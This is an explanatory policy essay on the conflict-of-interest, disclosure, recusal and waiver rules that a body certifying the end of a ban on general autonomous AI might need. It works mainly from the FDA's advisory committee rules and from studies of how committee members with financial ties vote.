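# Conflict-of-interest and independence rules for a body that certifies whether AI development may resume

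## What would the certifying body decide, and what counts as a conflict of interest?

A conditional ban on general autonomous AI would forbid developing AI systems that can handle most kinds of intellectual work and act for long periods without human direction, until a certifying body finds that the work can go ahead safely. Narrow tools, such as the software in self-driving cars, would stay legal. The certifying body is a panel or agency, and its vote on whether the banned work may resume is the exit decision. Rules on conflicts of interest and independence govern who may sit on the body, what members must disclose about their finances and ties, when they must stand aside, and who may appoint, pay and remove them. These rules are meant to prevent AI companies, governments and safety organisations (non-profits, institutes and campaign groups that work to reduce risks from AI) from settling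 the answer in advance.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* gives the idea in its shortest form. The institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, launched it on 22 October 2025, the day Semafor published *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025), and more than 70,000 people have signed it. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. They would lift it only once there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build such AI safely and keep it under control, and firm support from the public. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who regards the proposal as a demand for adequate safety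 measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. On that reading, the conditions for lifting the prohibition make up most of the policy, so it matters a great deal who decides whether they have been met.

Someone would have to decide whether each condition is met, including how broad the scientific consensus must be and whether scientists employed by AI companies count towards it. Public support would also be hard to judge. The institute released a US poll alongside its call, in which 64% of respondents wanted no superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. But the institute campaigns for the ban, and a company could just as easily pay for a poll with different wording.

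As of December 2026 no certifying body exists, and the bills that come closest would not quite create one. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on 3 September that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency, with a board of expert advisers, has rules and a process for reviewing models (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The pause would end when the regulator is ready, which does not require a finding that the technology is safe. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI drafted the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which a Labour MP introduced. It contains no clause on lifting its ban and gives the main powers to the Home Secretary. More than 70 MPs and peers support the bill, but the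 government does not (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

### The basic terms

The US National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009) gives a careful definition from medicine. It defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence a professional's judgment about the primary one. For a certifying body, the primary interest is a correct finding on safety. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends or colleagues. The conflict lies in the circumstances, so it exists whether or not the secondary interest sways the member. The National Academies reject the idea of judging an expert's decision and ignoring the shareholding, because outsiders can seldom establish a motive and people competent to judge the decision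 may be able to do so only after the harm has happened.

Most rules concentrate on money because officials can count and compare it, and so can regulate it more fairly than ambition or loyalty, though these may be just as corrupting. A member has a financial conflict of interest when the decision could affect a financial stake held by the member or someone close to them, for example if their spouse owns shares in an AI developer.

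US law makes it a crime for officials to take part in some decisions in which they have such a stake. The statute, reproduced in NIH's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, applies to officials of the executive branch and of independent agencies, including the temporary experts whom the government calls special employees. It covers recommendations and advice as well as votes, so it would apply even to a purely advisory panel. According to the Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016), employees must stand aside from a "particular matter" that would have a direct and predictable effect on their own financial interests, or on those of others that the law attributes to them. It is unclear whether an exit decision is a particular matter, because the statute lists things like applications, contracts and accusations, and a vote that reopens a whole field fits that list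 less neatly than a licence for one firm. Anyone drafting a founding law would want to state explicitly that an exit decision is a particular matter.

An appearance problem is a tie that breaks no such rule but would still lead a reasonable person to doubt a member's impartiality, such as ten years of joint papers with the head of research at an AI company or a close friendship with the founder of a campaign against AI. Authorities differ on how to treat these ties. Britain's National Audit Office says that the perception of competing interests can itself be a conflict. The National Academies are wary of distinguishing "actual" from "perceived" conflicts, because outsiders judge every conflict by appearances and because the distinction implies that a conflict becomes actual only when someone yields to it. For a certifying body, it is more useful to distinguish ties that a rule can list in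 advance from ties that someone must weigh case by case.

Disclosure means reporting one's interests to an ethics office, the public, or both. A member might list every grant and shareholding on a form that the body publishes. Recusal means staying out of a particular matter because of a conflict. A member who designed a company's safety tests, for example, would leave the room while colleagues discuss them. A waiver is written permission to take part despite a conflict. An ethics official might grant one to a specialist whose research a developer once paid for, if no other specialist in the same method of containing AI systems is available.

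Capture occurs when a regulator's decisions gradually come to favour a group it should judge impartially, and it can happen without any single improper tie. A certifying body would be captured, for example, if its staff had worked with the companies' own tests for so many years that they no longer thought to ask for others. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) warn of capture by both industry and ideology. They are writing about outside organisations that test AI systems or audit AI companies, whose findings a certifying body would use. They report that the pool of qualified people is small and overlaps heavily with the companies' own staff and contractors, and that the two groups often share a social circle and a way of thinking about AI risk. This is evidence that evaluators are exposed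 to capture, but it does not measure how much their findings have been biased.

### Independent of whom?

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors of AI companies should be free from commercial and political influence, and they urge a search for ways to pay auditors that make them depend less on the companies they audit. Those demands cover separate kinds of independence, and a body can have one without another.

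Lawmakers have focused mostly on conflicts of interest involving AI companies. According to Kalkar and colleagues' summary of US measures, a 2026 Illinois law requires auditors to be financially independent of the large AI developers, and an Ohio bill would require independence from the AI industry. An auditor who depends on grants from one donor with firm views about the ban could meet both requirements, as could an official whom a president can dismiss at will.

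The certifying body needs independence from governments because states have their own interests in whether AI development resumes. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would halt the most dangerous AI work, possibly for decades. All of them work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organisation. They would make the United States and China the first members of the treaty's governing council because they think no agreement can work without those two countries. This reflects where power lies, but it would also leave the treaty's future with the two states that have the most to gain or lose from ending it.

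Independence from funders covers every source of money, including those that are neither companies nor governments. A foundation that pays for half of a body's testing can influence it without ever giving an instruction, if the staff know which findings would make the next grant harder to get.

### Who gains from each answer

AI companies and their shareholders have the most obvious interest in resumption, since it would let the companies build their next product. Scher and colleagues concede that a halt would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They also count the loss of the US lead in AI among the drawbacks of their plan, so a leading state has its own reason to want the ban lifted. A trailing state might prefer delay because the ban erodes the leader's advantage.

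The interests in delay involve less money and are easier to overlook. A safety organisation recruits staff and raises funds by warning of a danger, and an official finding that the danger is under control would weaken its case to donors. Donors who have supported the cause for years may not welcome the finding either. None of this implies bad faith. The National Academies treat most secondary interests as legitimate, and object to them only when they outweigh the primary one.

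Some firms would profit from delay too. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would let people keep using existing AI models and building specialised ones. The company with the best general model when the ban began would face no better rival until the ban ended, and makers of specialised tools would not have to compete with new general systems.

An organisation's type is therefore a poor guide to whether it would benefit more from resuming development or from continuing a ban. For example, many outside evaluators are non-profits with a safety mission, but evaluators would have more paid work if development resumed with mandatory audits than during a ban. Illinois will require yearly audits of large AI developers from 2028, and a bill in Congress would require assessments every six months.

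Members of the certifying body also have a stake in the decision. If the body's only task is to decide when the ban should end, they would lose their posts by voting to resume. The agency in the Sanders and Casar bill would avoid this problem because it would also monitor advanced systems and enforce the permanent ban on superintelligence. A different design could create the opposite incentive. If a vote to resume would make a small panel the licensing authority for a vast industry, its members might favor resuming because they would gain power.

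### Two ways to be wrong

The body could let development resume too early or keep the ban too long. Scher and colleagues regard the first error as potentially irreversible, because nobody could correct the vote if an AI system permanently disempowered humanity. They report that many experts put the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction at around 10%.

The harm from the second error builds up gradually, through treatments and goods that are never developed. The error also carries a safety risk. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability to a third each year. If research continued in secret at that pace, a project would need about 1/240 as much computing power after five years and would be much harder for inspectors to find. Leaders might then have to weigh the risk of a hidden project against the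 risk of ending the ban.

Members need to weigh the harm of resuming too early (E) against the harm of waiting too long (L) to decide how sure they should be that development is safe. A member who wants to minimise expected harm should vote to resume only if the probability that development is unsafe is below L/(E + L). If E is 99 times L, that threshold is 1 in 100. A private stake in either decision shifts the threshold a member applies, and the member may not be aware of it.

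Rules that screen for only one side's interests would bias the result. Suppose a nine-member panel decides by simple majority. Three members have money in AI companies, three draw salaries from safety organisations, and three have no stake. If, as a crude simplification, the first six always vote with their interest, each side needs two of the three disinterested members. If the rules barred only company money and the seats stayed empty, resumption would need four of the six remaining votes and would fail even if all three disinterested members favoured it. Filling the seats with disinterested people would help only in part, because resumption would then need five of the six disinterested votes. If the rules instead barred only salaries from safety organisations and those seats stayed empty, one disinterested vote would be enough to end the ban.

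Someone who fears resuming too early more than resuming too late may welcome membership rules that favour delay. The Future of Life Institute also leans towards delay, since its prohibition would stand until both conditions hold. But a founding law can set a heavier burden of proof openly in the voting rule, for example by requiring seven votes of nine. A bias in the membership rules is harder to see and defend. It would also give the losing side a good reason to reject the decision, and the National Academies count public confidence as one of the two purposes of conflict rules.

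### One vote instead of many

Most bodies with detailed conflict rules decide often. Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration, for example, vote on many products, and researchers can later compare the votes with what happened to patients. An exit decision would leave almost no such record. If the members refused, nobody would learn whether development would have been safe, and if they wrongly consented, people might discover the mistake too late to act on it. Researchers also couldn't look for a pattern of favouritism, because there would be only one decision.

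The body might vote more than once, and approval is harder to reverse than refusal. After a refusal, those who want resumption can return every year, and they need to win only once. Scher and colleagues argue that once a dangerous system exists, governments have to control the running of AI systems as well as the training of new ones, which takes more intrusive measures.

The money at stake also far exceeds what a member earns. If resumption is worth $50 billion to a company and a member has a one-in-ten chance of casting the deciding vote, that member's vote is worth $5 billion to the company, several hundred times what a well-paid official earns in a career. With the same chance of deciding a routine licence worth $50 million, the vote would be worth $5 million.

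An adviser who recuses over one drug can still vote on the next, but on a body that decides a single question, recusal amounts to removal. Each recusal would also shift the majority, as the exclusions did on the panel of nine. If qualified people are as scarce as Kalkar and colleagues describe, the body would be under pressure to grant waivers instead, seating members with the ties the rules are meant to exclude.

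## How do the FDA's advisory committee rules work?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs, vaccines and medical devices companies may sell, and it often consults advisory committees of outside experts first. These committees face the same staffing problem that a certifying body would face, because the people who know most about a new drug have often worked for its maker or a rival. Congress and the FDA have rewritten the rules for screening committee members several times, so a certifying body could learn from those changes as well as borrow from the detailed rules themselves.

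A committee discusses the evidence in public and votes on a recommendation, but the FDA makes the final decision. *FDA Advisory Committee Conflict of Interest* (Williams, 2009), a report for the US Congress, noted that the commissioner typically follows the recommendations but may disregard them.

Most members are special government employees. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) limits such employees to 130 days of government work, paid or unpaid, in any 365-day period. They keep their main jobs as professors or hospital doctors. The criminal conflict statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, applies to them in full, but some other ethics rules are less strict for them. For example, according to NIH's *Overview of the Ethics Rules for Special Government Employees*, a member who has served 60 days or fewer in the past year may still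 represent a client before the health department, unless the committee is working on the same case.

Some committees also include non-voting industry representatives, who present the companies' point of view. They may discuss a product even if they work for a competitor and own its shares. This exemption covers only the interests of the group a member represents, so a consumer representative who owned $30,000 of the applicant's shares would need a waiver.

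### From the financial report to the exemptions

Under the FDA's (2008) guidance, before members report anything, staff ask whether the meeting concerns a "particular matter", meaning a decision focused on specific people or companies or on an identifiable class of them. If it does not, no member has a financial conflict and all may vote. The FDA reached that conclusion about a meeting on how to word press releases about product recalls, because the discussion concerned so many firms.

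If the meeting concerns a particular matter, staff list the products and companies that it could affect. For a new drug, the companies are the one applying for approval, known as the sponsor, and the makers of close competitors. Each member receives the list with Form FDA 3410, a confidential financial report that they must complete for each such meeting. If a member declares a relevant interest in a company missing from the list, staff add the company and check the other members for interests in it.

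The regulations contain an example about two invented companies, which a few more details can extend into a full case. Alpha Drug Co. wants approval for a lung cancer drug that would compete with the only similar one, made by Mega Drug Co. An oncologist on the committee, Dr Lane, reports the following:

- Lane owns $20,000 of Mega shares, and Lane's spouse owns another $12,000.
- Lane has $100,000 in a diversified mutual fund that holds some Alpha shares.
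- Lane's university has a $400,000 contract with Alpha to test a kidney drug, on which Lane does no work.
- Alpha paid Lane $8,000 for advice on a heart drug, under a contract that ended four months ago.

Staff then apply section 208(a), which bans taking part "personally and substantially" in matters with a direct and predictable effect on one's finances. An effect is direct if a close causal link connects the decision to the gain or loss, and predictable if there is a real, not speculative, possibility of it. The size of the gain or loss doesn't matter at this stage. Approval of Alpha's drug would cut Mega's sales, so Lane's shares trigger the ban even if they would lose only a few hundred dollars in value.

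A member's interests include those of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner, an organisation in which the member is an officer, director, trustee or employee, and any employer with whom the member is negotiating for a job. Lane therefore has to count the spouse's shares and the university's contracts. But the kidney contract does not count here, because nothing suggests that a decision about a lung cancer drug would affect it. It would count if the committee were reviewing the kidney drug and could cause Alpha to order more testing from the university.

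The Office of Government Ethics exempts interests it considers too small or remote to matter. Shares are exempt only if they are publicly traded, and the limits apply to the combined holdings of the member, spouse and minor children.

| Holding | Kind of matter | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in companies that are parties, such as a drug's sponsor | Specific parties | $15,000 in total |
| Shares in other affected companies, such as competitors | Specific parties | $25,000 in total, including any shares in parties |
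| Shares in affected companies | A whole class, such as an industry | $25,000 in one company and $50,000 in all |
| Funds that concentrate on the affected industry | Any | $50,000 in total |
| Diversified funds | Any | None |

The Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised the limit in the table's top row from $5,000. Lane's mutual fund is exempt regardless of its size. The Mega shares are not exempt, because the couple's $32,000 holding exceeds the $25,000 limit for stock in a competitor. The simplest solution would be to sell $7,000 of the shares, so that Lane would need no waiver for the rest. In the regulations' version of this example, the member holds $20,000 of Mega shares and may take part.

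### The appearance test

Section 208 covers only current interests and those under negotiation, so it doesn't apply to Lane's old contract with Alpha. The contract falls under a separate impartiality rule, 5 CFR 2635.502. The FDA's *Procedures for Evaluating Appearance Issues and Granting Authorizations* (2016), a draft published for comment, explains how staff would apply that rule. The Office of Government Ethics' *Modernization Updates to Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees* (2024) later revised the wider standards, so the draft is a better guide to the method than to the current wording.

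The rule lists "covered relationships" that can cast doubt on a member's impartiality when the other person or organisation is a party to the matter or represents one. A member has such a relationship with anyone they do business with, close relatives, and any organisation they worked for or advised in the past year. The same applies to groups in which the member actively participates, such as a charity they help to run. Paying dues or donating money doesn't count as active participation. Separately, staff consider the finances of everyone in the member's household, including adult children and unrelated housemates, but not guests who stay for a month or less.

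The FDA reads the rule broadly when a committee member leads an institution. Lane is an ordinary university employee, so the university's kidney contract probably creates no appearance problem. It would create one if Lane were dean of the medical school, even with no personal role in the research.

A catch-all covers ties that fit none of the listed categories. The draft mentions a close friendship with the person who holds a product's patent, past involvement in a lawsuit over the product, and a long and lucrative relationship with the sponsor that ended more than a year ago. The rule makes members responsible for raising such ties, although the FDA can also act on what it already knows.

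Staff then decide whether the tie would trouble a reasonable person who knew the facts. If so, the member may take part only if the FDA decides that its interest in having the member there outweighs the concern about the agency's integrity. Officials weigh six factors:

1. the nature of the relationship
2. the effect on the finances of the person with whom the member has it
3. the importance of the member's role
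4. the sensitivity of the matter
5. the difficulty of finding another expert
6. any change in the member's duties that would ease the doubt

The small fee and the unrelated heart drug favour an authorisation for Lane, but a bitter public dispute over Alpha's lung cancer drug would count against it. If the meeting took place nine months later, the contract would be more than a year old and would not normally matter. The FDA could also compromise by letting Lane join the discussion without voting, or by letting Lane give a presentation, answer questions about it and then withdraw.

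This test is much less predictable than the dollar limits. Two officials could weigh the same six factors and disagree about Lane, and the Office of Government Ethics intended agencies to have that discretion. It lets officials deal with ties that the drafters didn't think to list. For a certifying body, the third and fourth factors would usually count against a member, because an exit decision would be binding and extremely sensitive. The FDA, by contrast, treats the advisory nature of a committee's vote as a reason to let someone take part.

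### Two kinds of waiver

If Lane kept all the Mega shares, Lane could not vote without a waiver. Section 208 allows two kinds of waiver, each with its own test. Under section 208(b)(1), which the FDA uses for regular government employees, an official must find that the interest is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect the integrity of the person's work. The size of the interest relative to the person's wealth is relevant. A $32,000 holding is 2% of the assets of someone with $1.6 million and 40% of the assets of someone with $80,000.

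Section 208(b)(3) allows waivers for special government employees, such as Lane, who serve on advisory committees. An official must certify that the need for the member's services outweighs the potential for a conflict. The official may consider how unusual the member's qualifications are and how hard it would be to find a similar expert without the conflict. The statute sets no maximum on the interest that can be waived, so the official can waive a large one if the member's expertise is rare enough.

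In both cases the official responsible for the appointment, or someone with delegated authority, must issue the waiver in writing before the member acts. The official should consult the Office of Government Ethics where practicable and must send it a copy. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an official deciding on a (b)(1) waiver may not rely on statements about the employee's good character. But the official who decides whether the conflict matters may also be the one who wants the expert on the committee. The White House has already used a (b)(1) waiver in AI policy, in 2025, for David Sacks, its adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

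The FDA's 2008 guidance added stricter tests, under which some ties ruled out a waiver. Members could not review a product if they led research on it, for the same use, under a contract with its sponsor, or if they led research on a competing product with the competitor's money. The ban also covered the head of the department running such a study if that person drew salary support from the study, advised on its design or reviewed its data.

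Next, staff applied a $50,000 limit to a member's disqualifying interests, including those of the member's spouse and minor children. Members over the limit would generally not take part, however much the committee needed them. For a continuing contract, staff counted one year's payment. Lane's $32,000 would be under the limit. If Lane also had a three-year, $60,000 contract to advise Mega on its lung cancer drug, and approval of Alpha's drug would affect it, staff would add $20,000, and the total of $52,000 would be over the limit. Only the commissioner could make an exception, in rare cases.

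The ceiling has a large gap because it does not cover the interests of a member's employer, according to the FDA (2008) notice announcing the guidance. A professor with $51,000 of shares would generally be excluded, while one whose university had a $5 million contract at stake could still seek a waiver, provided none of the absolute bars applied. That may be reasonable if professors care more about their savings than about their university's income, but the case is weaker for a professor whose laboratory depends on the contract.

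Staff also had to show that Lane would provide "essential expertise". They did not have to prove that the committee could not function without Lane, but showing that Lane's absence would be inconvenient was not enough. In most cases they were to document a search for an equally qualified person with fewer conflicts, looking at other committees, existing consultants and the wider field. If the search failed, Lane would probably satisfy the statutory balancing test too, and the FDA could grant a waiver for Lane to take part as a voting or non-voting member.

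### What the public learns

Title 21 of the U.S. Code requires the FDA to publish each conflict-of-interest waiver on its website at least 15 days before the meeting. If the agency learns of the conflicting interest less than 30 days before the meeting, it must publish the waiver as soon as practicable, and no later than the day of the meeting. The notice gives the type, nature and size of the interest and the reasons for the waiver.

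The FDA's (2014) disclosure template reports the value of financial interests in ranges. Lane's notice would list shares in Mega, describe Mega as a competing firm, and give the shares' value as $25,001 to $50,000. The ranges for an employer's interests are wider, and the highest is "over $300,000", so a reader could not tell a $400,000 contract from a $40 million one. To attend the meeting, Lane would have to sign a statement agreeing to the notice's publication.

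Much of what Lane reported would remain confidential, because the FDA must publish waivers but not exempt holdings or authorisations under the appearance rule. The public might not hear about the $8,000 from Alpha, the company whose drug is under review. If Lane sold $7,000 of Mega shares to qualify for the exemption, the statute would not require the FDA to publish anything about the remaining $25,000.

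The FDA must also report to Congress every year on how many of the people it approached did not take part because of a financial conflict, how many did not take part for other reasons, and what share of the members who served needed no waiver. A certifying body would benefit from collecting the same figures, because without them it would have only anecdotes to judge whether its rules keep experts from serving.

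### How the rules changed

A 1997 law let the FDA grant waivers to drug panel members with conflicts of interest only if their expertise was essential and the agency disclosed the conflict. The FDA still withheld the details of these conflicts until a Justice Department opinion in 2001. In January 2002, it drafted guidance on disclosing them for meetings about specific products.

Waivers were common. A National Academies study of the committees found that the law treated so many relationships as disqualifying that almost every member was affected, and the FDA had to consider waivers at almost every meeting. According to the study, this gave the impression of a seriously compromised system. That was a judgment about how the waivers looked, and the study acknowledged that it had not measured public opinion.

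From 2000 to 2008, FDA staff used a set of tables to help them decide on waivers. The tables sorted each interest by type, by level of involvement (low, medium or high) and by the kind of meeting, and staff then considered further factors for and against the member. The FDA later conceded that its centres had struggled to reach consistent results that the public could understand. The 2008 flowchart replaced the tables and applied the same questions to almost every meeting and every kind of financial interest. This made the process less precise, since it treated $50,000 of shares and $50,000 of consulting fees alike, though they may not influence a person equally.

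Williams recounts that press reports in 2006 and 2007 described the committees as biased towards approval and full of members with conflicts. Congress then passed a law in 2007 that extended the essential-expertise test to all FDA advisory committees and capped waivers. The cap was based on the share of places at 2007 meetings that went to people with waivers. Under the U.S. Code's *Conflicts of interest* (2011), the FDA could grant waivers at no more than 95% of that rate in fiscal year 2008, falling by five points a year to 75% in 2012. If one place in five had needed a waiver in 2007, the limit would have been 19% in 2008 and 15% in 2012.

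A cap on waivers pushes the agency to search harder for experts without conflicts, and outsiders can easily check compliance. But it does not account for how much each committee needs waivers. The limit applied to the FDA as a whole, so a waiver for one committee left fewer for the others. Under the 2008 guidance, staff were to withhold a waiver that met every other test if granting it would exceed the cap. A committee on a rare disease with only a dozen specialists could lose out to one on a common condition, depending on how the agency divided the waivers.

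There was some evidence that waivers gave committees more expertise. The FDA commissioned a consultancy, Eastern Research Group, to study 16 committees, and it reported in October 2007. According to Williams, the consultants found that experts without conflicts were hard to assemble and that members with waivers appeared significantly more qualified than those without. The sample was small, and the FDA both paid for the study and granted the waivers. Better qualifications also do not show that the members gave better advice. Studies of their votes are more informative on that point.

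In 2012 Congress removed both the cap and the essential-expertise test, effective 1 October. Removing the test mattered more, because the cap's schedule covered only the fiscal years up to 2012, the last of which had ended the day before. Without the expertise test, the FDA returned to the general balancing test in section 208(b)(3), under which a member's usefulness only has to outweigh the conflict. In place of the old limits, Congress told the agency to ask companies, patient groups and professional societies for possible members at least every 180 days.

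The FDA still referred to its 2008 guidance as its policy in 2014, so the $50,000 ceiling outlasted the law that prompted it. But guidance does not bind the agency, so a later commissioner could drop the ceiling without asking Congress. The designers of a certifying body would have to choose which limits to put in the founding law and which to leave to the body's ethics office. The FDA's history suggests that a numerical cap on waivers is poorly suited to the law, since the right number depends on how many experts are available. A ceiling on personal holdings is better suited, because members can comply by selling assets.

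### The committees since 2025

In April 2025 the FDA adopted a policy against seating employees of the companies it regulates on its advisory committees, except where the law requires industry representatives, as it does on medical device panels. These employees may still attend meetings and speak as members of the public. The policy mainly affects nonvoting industry representatives, because screening already kept most company employees out of decisions about their employer's products. It will therefore probably have little effect on votes, although committees may hear less about how a product is made or tested.

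The FDA has changed how it uses the committees more than who sits on them. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said the agency wanted to move away from committee meetings on individual drugs. That summer the FDA had also invited experts of its own choosing to discuss antidepressants in pregnancy and hormone treatment for menopause, outside the advisory committee system. The health secretary had also dismissed every member of a separate committee that advises the government on vaccines.

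Conflict rules can't prevent an agency from bypassing a committee in this way, because screening starts only when someone calls a meeting. A certifying body would be safer if the founding law kept the ban in force until the body voted to end it. A government that disliked the members could then refuse to convene them, but it could not lift the ban by asking someone else.

### One product or a whole industry

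The FDA's method works best when a decision concerns one product, because staff can name the sponsor and its competitors, and most experts will have no stake in most of them. An exit decision would affect every company that could build general autonomous AI, as well as chip makers, data-centre owners, makers of specialised AI tools and investors in all of these. The list of affected companies and investors sent out with the financial form could run to hundreds of names.

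US conflict-of-interest law treats government matters differently depending on whom they affect. A drug application is a particular matter involving specific parties. A safety regulation for meat-packing plants is a particular matter of general applicability, because it focuses on an identifiable class of companies without naming any. A safety regulation for every employer in the country is neither, because it affects a large and diverse group, so officials may work on it regardless of their financial interests.

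An exit decision looks most like the meat-packing rule, because it would lift a prohibition on the developers of one kind of system. But a member with AI shares could argue that general AI would affect every employer, so the decision is too broad to count as a particular matter. Under the regulations, a bill to reform the whole health care system is not a particular matter, but a section limiting the price of prescription drugs is, because it focuses on pharmaceutical companies. By that reasoning, the conflict rules would cover a vote on whether developers may resume, but not a debate about whether society wants general AI. If an ethics official decided that the vote was not a particular matter, the FDA's flowchart would end at its first question and a member with $1 million in AI shares could vote.

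Treating the decision as a matter of general applicability would still weaken the rules. The limit on shares would rise, as the table shows. More importantly, a special government employee on an advisory committee may take part in such a matter even if it affects their employer, as long as it affects the employer only as part of a class. In the regulations' example, a chemist at a drug company that is developing an AIDS vaccine helps write standards for AIDS vaccine trials. On the same basis, an engineer at an AI company could help advise on whether AI development should resume, without a waiver or any published disclosure.

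This exemption has two limits that would exclude some company employees. It covers salaries but not shares, and the separate exemption for small shareholdings applies only to publicly traded companies, so an engineer with any stock in a private AI developer would need a waiver. The salary exemption also doesn't apply if the decision has a "special or distinct effect" on the employer. The regulations give an example of such an effect under a parallel exemption for academics on leave, in which a university is one of only two or three likely to win grants from a programme open to all. A company with one of the three most advanced AI systems would be in a similar position, but one with the twentieth most advanced might not be. The regulations set no number at which the effect stops being distinct.

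The exemption and the (b)(3) waiver, with its generous balancing test, apply only to advisory committees. Members of a certifying body with a binding vote could use neither, and would have to show under (b)(1) that their interest was insubstantial. A legislature that made the body advisory, perhaps to let elected politicians make the final decision, would therefore loosen the body's conflict rules without amending them.

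The appearance rule would also be much weaker. Its list of covered relationships applies when the other person or organisation is a party or represents one, and an exit decision might have no parties. The list would cover someone who left an AI company six months ago if that company applied for a licence, but not automatically if the body voted on the whole industry. The same is true of the director of a safety organisation. Officials would have to rely on the rule's catch-all provision, and the FDA expects matters of general applicability to raise fewer appearance problems than decisions about a single company. That expectation is probably wrong for an exit decision, so the founding law would need its own list of relationships that count whether or not anyone is formally a party.

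The unlimited exemption for diversified funds is also harder to defend when a decision could move the whole market. Suppose a member has $600,000 in a broad share fund, with 30% of it in companies whose shares would rise 20% after a vote to resume. The member would gain $36,000 and could vote, while a colleague with $30,000 of shares in one of those companies would gain $6,000 and have to recuse themselves.

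## Do disclosure and recusal change how committees vote?

FDA committee members vote on the record, so researchers can compare their declared ties with thousands of votes. Most ties make little detectable difference to how members vote, though having ties only to the drug's sponsor seems to matter more. Excluding the votes of members with ties rarely changes which side wins. The evidence on disclosure comes mostly from laboratory experiments, and in some of them disclosure made advice worse.

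### Recounting the votes

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2001 to 2004. At least one member or voting consultant declared a financial tie at 73% of the meetings, but the FDA recused members only 22 times. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA for fuller disclosure.

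The researchers found 76 meetings with a usable yes-or-no vote on a specific product and recounted the votes without the members who had conflicts of interest. No result changed. The margin became less favourable to the product at 31 meetings, became more favourable at 8 and stayed the same at 4. The other meetings had no voters with conflicts.

The 31 meetings are weaker evidence of bias than they look, because excluding members with conflicts of interest can shrink a drug's margin even when they voted the same way as their colleagues. If a panel votes 10 to 0 for a drug and three of the ten have conflicts, excluding those three cuts the margin from ten to seven. Up to half of the votes in the recount were unanimous in the drug's favour.

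Comparing tied and untied members of the same panel avoids this problem. Lurie and colleagues found that members with any kind of tie were 1.10 times as likely to vote yes as untied members (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.17). If untied members had a 50% chance of voting yes, tied members would have had a 55% chance.

Oddly, members with ties to a competitor were more likely to support a product that would probably take sales from the company that paid them (relative risk 1.20, interval 1.12 to 1.28). For ties to the sponsor, the relative risk was 0.74, but it came from only 11 meetings, and its interval (0.39 to 1.39) is wide enough to include a large bias in either direction. The researchers suggested that the FDA may have screened out the worst sponsor ties, or that members with any industry tie may be friendlier to industry. In testimony for the consumer group CSPI (2024), Lurie later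 called the relationship between ties and votes "small".

The FDA interpreted the competitor result as reassuring because those members were voting against their own financial interest. It then paid Eastern Research Group, the consultancy that had studied committee members' expertise, to extend the analysis. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) largely reproduced the original figures, then added later meetings and the committees on medical devices and biological products, for a total of 172 meetings. The pattern was the same but weaker. The relative risk was 0.85 for sponsor ties, 1.13 for competitor ties and 1.07 for any tie, and all three intervals included 1 (no difference).

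Unanimous votes had a large effect on their recount. Once they set those aside, removing members with sponsor ties lowered the product's margin at 19 meetings and raised it at 18. Removing everyone with a tie changed the outcome at 7 of 139 meetings, but six of those changes only created or broke a tied vote. The one clear reversal concerned FluMist, a nasal flu vaccine. The committee had voted 9 to 6 that its benefits outweighed its risks for children aged one to four with no history of wheezing.

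In *FDA Advisory Committees* (2013), a third group, the Searle Civil Justice Institute, examined 5,719 votes from 1997 to 2012. Experts with ties voted for approval 64.2% of the time and those without ties 62.6%, a gap that chance could easily explain. The gaps were larger for consumer representatives (69.0% against 55.9%) and patient representatives (85.7% against 68.2%), though the evidence for each was weak (p = 0.08). Lawyers from Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline sat on the institute's board of overseers, so researchers on both sides of this debate had ties of their own.

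By contrast, excluding members with ties would have changed the result of a well-known 2005 committee meeting on the risks of three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Lurie and colleagues report that members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without ties. Without the tied members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. Critics picked out this meeting because it looked bad, so it cannot show how often conflicts change results. But the recounts leave out meetings that the FDA did not class as being about a specific product, including this one. An exit decision would also concern a whole class of systems, so the recounts provide the least evidence about the kind of meeting it would most resemble.

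### Ties to one company and ties to several

The early studies put everyone with a tie to the sponsor into one group, including people who also worked for the sponsor's competitors. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) separated those people from members with ties only to the sponsor. It used a much larger set of records, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011.

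Pham-Kanter reports odds ratios, which compare tied and untied members' odds of voting yes (the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no). Members whose only ties were to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in the sponsor's favor (p = 0.03). For members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors, the ratio was 1.16, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect (p = 0.48). Members who sat on advisory boards for the sponsor alone had 4.97 times the odds (p = 0.005).

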